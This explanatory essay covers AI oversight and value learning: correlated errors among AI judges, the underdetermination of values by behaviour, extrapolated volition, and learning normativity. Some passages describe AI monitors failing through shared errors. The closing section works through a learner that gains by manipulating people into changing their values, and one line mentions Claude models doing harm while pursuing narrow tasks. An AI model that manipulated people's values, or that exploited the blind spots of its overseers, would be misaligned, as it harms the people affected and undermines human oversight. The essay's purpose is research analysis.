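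*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that such overlap also distorts AI judgement. The researchers measured how much more often models agreed than their accuracy alone would predict. Then they asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

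Similarity between teacher and student also limits what the student can learn. In weak-to-strong experiments on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. On some questions, the teacher was right but the student was wrong even when trained on correct labels. Students trained by the weak teachers got 42% of these questions right. So the teachers sometimes passed on their own knowledge as well as drawing out what the students already knew.

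Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI judges will become less able to catch one another's errors just as people come to depend on them more. The researchers did not establish what causes this correlation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) later supported this trend by comparing 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

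Using judges from several companies therefore helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues found that with one method of reading models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it didn't fall at all. Choosing more accurate models made a bigger difference. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that both tended to make the same mistakes.

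More judges don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

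Repeated answers from one model can be worth even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from a single small model were typically worth about 1.1 independent ones. Voting among copies in Christiano's reliability amplification would have the same problem if the copies' errors were this strongly correlated.

Kohli estimated that human panels are about twice as independent as panels of models. But in that study the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake shared by most people would have counted as correct.

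### What fresh human checks can and can't catch

Some shared errors can be detected without human help. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they share an error, because both statements can't be true. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, they contradict neither themselves nor each other. Gorbett and colleagues proved that without correct labels or further assumptions, nobody can distinguish this case from one in which both models are right.

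People can reveal some of these hidden errors by judging the same cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes AI judges whose ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's self-reports, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Adding more AI judges would have made the ratings look more reliable without removing the bias. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that testing on more tasks doesn't remove a judge's systematic distortion either.

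This works only for mistakes that people can recognise. Suppose a learner's 10% error consists of 6 points of mistakes that human checkers would recognise and 4 points that they wouldn't. Each round, fresh human checks remove half of the recognisable mistakes, but training also favours whatever the checkers approve, which adds half a point of mistakes they can't recognise.

| | Error that people measure | True error |
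|---|---|---|
| Start | 6% | 10% |
| After one round | 3% | 7.5% |
| After two | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| After three | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| After four | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| After five | 0.2% | 6.7% |

The measured error keeps falling towards zero, but the true error starts rising after the third round. More human checks of the same kind wouldn't reveal this rise. To detect it, people would have to learn to recognise some of the hidden mistakes, perhaps by reflecting for longer or living with the results of a decision.

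## What human behaviour leaves undecided about human values

To say that people fail to recognise a mistake about values, we have to assume that there is a right answer. A learner that kept improving would get closer to that answer. It would have to rely mainly on what people do, since that is most of what a value learner can observe. But the same behaviour fits very different values, and observing more of it doesn't solve the problem.

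### One choice with several explanations

Suppose a woman throws out a box that has her mother's letters in it. To explain this, a learner needs an account of what she values and an account of how she gets from her values to a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way a person gets from values to choices a planner. Each row of this table predicts what the woman did:

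| How she chooses | Value of throwing the letters out | Value of keeping them | What a helper should do next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks what she values most | 1 | 0 | Throw them out |
| Picks what she values least | −1 | 0 | Keep them |
| Does the same thing whatever she values | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Picks what she values most, but forgot the letters were there | −1 | 0 | Keep them |

Most people would give the last explanation, but the other three can fit everything she ever does. To explain her as perfectly rational, as in the first row, the learner gives 1 point to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The perfectly irrational woman has the opposite values and always picks the worst option, which leads to the same behaviour. That explanation happens to be right about the letters, but it also implies that whenever she eats, she would rather go hungry.

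Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. In their proof, the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to observe. It can predict her perfectly and still not know whether to rescue the letters. Whatever it does, even if it acts cautiously, she might have values for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

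### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. Turning a person's real values and planner into their opposites adds little more than two minus signs to that program, so the real explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

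The first three explanations in the table may be simpler than the real one. Perhaps the shortest way to predict the woman's behaviour is to work out what she wants and which mistakes she makes. A program can do that, then add a short line that defines her values as doing exactly what it predicts. The result is never much longer than the real explanation, and it may be much shorter, because the real one also has to specify how much of each choice was a mistake.

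A full explanation of human behaviour can take a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of a bias called anchoring. The explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. If such details make the correct explanation just 20 bits longer than a wrong one, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit will favour the wrong one by about a million to one.

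Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the real explanation is longer, and they support this with psychology but do not prove it. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the real explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first.

### Assumptions about human error

People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Armstrong's forum post *Normative assumptions* gives anchoring as an example, since almost everyone regards it as a bias rather than a reflection of what people value.

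One such assumption is that people's stated regrets are accurate. Suppose the woman learns what was in the box and says she wishes she had kept it. The learner can then rule out that she wanted the letters gone or didn't care. If she also says she is glad she ate breakfast, it can rule out that she is perfectly irrational. But speech is behaviour too, so the learner can't tell from watching her whether her regrets are accurate, and somebody has to build that assumption in. A later post, also called *Normative assumptions*, extends the idea to other things people say about themselves, and notes that they sometimes lie or leave things out. For example, the woman might express regret only because her sister is listening.

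A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If she is calculating the odds from the cards, she wants the money, and if she is reading Bob's manner, she wants to flatter him. To tell which she is doing, the learner has to know what her brain activity represents, which takes further assumptions.

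People also agree less about human error than the anchoring example suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with standard decision theory. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also affect how people describe their own values.

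So a learner can surpass its teachers where their shared assumptions are enough to identify a mistake, as with the letters. But it can't work out whose assumptions to use when they differ just by predicting the teachers' behaviour better. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano recommends that researchers pay particular attention to how they model mistakes and to how hard it is to find a better way to act than the one the learner observed.

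### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps the right answer is what people would conclude under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't really help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known.

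Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should do this for humanity as a whole, working out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as a goal only for designers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal. It also limits the AI to acting on wishes that most people would share under those conditions.

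Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as someone explained. Other conclusions might seem obvious to him only after years of education, and he couldn't understand the most distant ones as he is now. The process might also give unpredictable or contradictory results, as with someone who wants a banana only when he doesn't have one. If the results were too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

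On this view, an AI exceeds human judgement when its judgements match those of the wiser people we could become and ours don't. Fred can confirm that the AI was right about the diamond by opening the box. Only the wiser people we could become could confirm the AI's more distant conclusions, and they exist only in its predictions.

Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge" approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he pointed out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000, so a judge from the past might reject real moral progress. He didn't expect to answer ten such questions correctly himself, and left open whether a judge would be necessary.

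He also accepted that different starting definitions of what people would want might lead to different results, each the best by its own standard. He thought this was fine as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. If he was right, two learners could both keep improving on human judgement indefinitely without ever reaching the same conclusions.

### Wishes that are easier to learn

In 2015, Christiano distinguished between ambitious and narrow value learning. An ambitious learner tries to work out everything people want, even on questions they answer inconsistently, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. Christiano doubted that there is a single fact about what a person wants in many of these cases. A narrow learner tries to understand what people are doing now and their more immediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources,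 and coming to understand what they want. Christiano thought an AI might be able to put all its ingenuity into these goals and leave people to answer the deeper questions later, with its help.

A narrow learner might exceed human judgement by noticing before people do that a plan would make them lose control. People could often recognise this, because they already understand the goal and can partly test it, for instance by trying to stop the system. But people can also lose control gradually. Officials who approve every proposal from an AI because they no longer understand the alternatives may still feel in charge.

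A reader asked how a narrow learner would know when a goal had stopped making sense. For example, people want dollars, but they would stop wanting them if dollars bought nothing. To work out what they would want instead, the AI might need to know what they wanted the money for, which would mean learning the deeper values it was supposed to avoid learning. One answer was that the AI could keep asking people what they want and get by with a rough idea of their deeper values, such as that they don't want to die.

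Christiano also hoped that an AI could help people think by correcting errors that they would recognise as errors. The same reader wondered whether human thinking is safe only because people can't change their own minds in every way they would like. For example, someone might want to become completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. He can't, so he keeps thinking and eventually realises that wanting this was a mistake. With an AI's help, he might have succeeded. As with Wei Dai's overseer who rejects criticism, the wish that the AI serves prevents the correction.

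### When feedback can change the standards

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, suggests that learning values may be like learning a language. Children learn correct English from adults who make mistakes. Grammar books, existing texts and speakers' opinions are all evidence of what is correct, but none is the final authority. Even so, people could tell if a system used the language better than they do, since they often recognise a better sentence that they didn't think of themselves.

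Demski calls this learning normativity. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that people can't write down a goal itself, a perfect rule for learning it, or a perfect rule for improving that rule. Demski wants a system that can learn at all these levels and treats no feedback as final. People could criticise how it thinks as well as what it does, and new feedback could change how it interprets earlier feedback.

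Suppose a rater has always preferred confident answers and later tells the system that their confidence misled her. An ordinary reward model would add this comment to its data and leave the old ratings unchanged. Demski's system would give less weight to the old ratings that confidence probably influenced, and it might also give less weight to similar ratings from other people. It could therefore correct some mistakes that all its teachers had made, as long as one of them eventually recognised the pattern.

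For a value-learning AI, exceeding human judgement would mean applying people's standards more consistently than they do, including their standards for changing their minds. People could check each revision as it happened. But after many revisions, a conclusion that is right by the new standards might look wrong by the original ones, and nobody would have the authority to decide which standards to use.

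Demski hasn't found a design that does all this. In Demski's first attempt, people's feedback could change the system's goals, but the system could never change how it interpreted a given piece of feedback. The mathematics is also difficult, because the system has to consider hypotheses about which hypotheses to trust. Its trust in a hypothesis may then depend partly on how much it already trusts that hypothesis, and it is unclear how new evidence should change such beliefs. One critic doubted that people could give good feedback at such abstract levels, where they often miss things that would be obvious in a particular case. The critic thought a system with a reasonable idea of being helpful might be good enough.

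### Outside checks for facts and values

People can tell that a chess program is better than its teachers when it beats them, even if none of them understands its moves. A proof checker can confirm each step of a proof that no mathematician could have found. In both cases, people agreed on the standard in advance and can apply it without trusting the learner. The AI agents that researched alignment methods had the same advantage when they worked on problems whose solutions could be scored.

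Many value judgements depend partly on facts that people can check in the same way, such as which box holds the diamond or how many minutes a tram line would save. Researchers can also use regret for a test similar to the one suggested for weak-to-strong students, by waiting to see whether a learner predicted people's regrets better than those people did themselves.

But regret is an imperfect test because people adapt to what they have. Someone choosing between two careers might end up happy with either and be glad not to have chosen the other. The learner could predict this correctly and still not know which career to recommend.

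Consistency is a weaker check. If someone prefers the tram to the market, the market to a park and the park to the tram, at least one of those preferences has to change. But a consistent set of values stays consistent if every preference is reversed, so checking for consistency can't rule out the perfectly irrational woman either.

### Do language models already know?

Language models pick up many human assumptions about error from their training text. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty of specifying values with the example of a person who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, which a genie might grant by throwing her out. GPT-4 would not interpret the wish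 that way.

Barnett argued that people could now ask a model such as GPT-4 how good an outcome was and get a usable answer. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected this to be hard, and concluded that they should become somewhat more optimistic. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting an AI to hold values rather than just know about them. He also wanted a powerful AI to have values such as accepting correction and limiting its side effects, which he thought a model wouldn't learn from human text because people don't have them. One reader answered that people do write about these values, so a model could still learn what they are.

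Another critic said that an AI could also call a random number and ask whoever answered what was good, but that this wouldn't solve much of the alignment problem. Others replied that a language model could be part of the AI and follow its whole train of thought, while a stranger on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision.

Some readers questioned whether knowing and caring are so easy to separate. They asked how anyone could know that training which changes a model's behaviour has changed only its predictions. Another thought that language models already cared about people's preferences to some extent, and that the main question was whether they would still care as they became more powerful. The security incidents of 2026 support the critics on this point, because Claude models that can discuss ethics well still did harm while pursuing narrow tasks.

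Even if Barnett is right, a model that judges as well as an average person has only matched the people who taught it. Barnett regarded Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as something to hope for in an ideal world, and thought people could avoid extinction without it. Much of the argument came from using "human values" both for the answers people give now and for those they would give after ideal reflection. GPT-4's answers can be compared only with the ones people give now, because nobody knows what people would say after ideal reflection.

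### Whose values, and when

It also matters whose values a model has learned. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* describes how a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The model presented Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty. It had received little alignment training, and later models may do better. But a model can know a lot about human values and still describe one group's values from another group's point of view.

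*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most didn't define values and relied on preferences instead. It warns that this can reduce complex cultural ideas to a choice between two options, and that replacing human raters with AI judges may leave people with fewer ways to challenge the values that models learn.

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's wishes wouldn't determine how to combine them. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, whereas a simple vote would give the opposite result. He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He soon decided that such rules were partly guesses, and that people's extrapolated wishes should be able to replace them.

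In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target, because some people are sociopaths or sadists. Most people would probably leave out a sadist's wish to cause pain, but doing so relies on a moral standard that doesn't come from adding up what everyone wants.

An AI that is learning people's values can also change those values. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Besides steering what people tell it, as in the earlier examples, a learner can gain by changing the people themselves, even if it is nearly certain that their new wishes shouldn't count.

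Suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 10 by her present values. The learner could instead change her so that she wants something very easy to provide. By her present values, the result would be worth 9.5. If her new values counted, it would be worth 100. The learner gives this only a 1% chance, but changing her is still worth more on average:

0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides someone's values when it puts her in a situation where her own choices serve those values badly. This definition fits the manipulative advertisements, but we can apply it only if we already know her values. The definition also has no neutral baseline, so an AI that could make her perfectly rational but doesn't would count as overriding her values too.

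If future people disagree with us, they may be wiser than we are, or the AI may have damaged their judgement. A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* suggested two ways to tell. One is to give both sides' information to people slightly more capable than either group and see whom they support. The other is to ask whether the change has left people much less able to survive without advanced technology. People who spent their lives having their pleasure centres stimulated would clearly fail the second test, but subtler changes could easily pass it, and the commenter proposed it only as an occasional tie-breaker. Both tests also rest on normative assumptions about what makes someone's judgement trustworthy, and people would need to choose those assumptions before an AI had much influence over what they found convincing.
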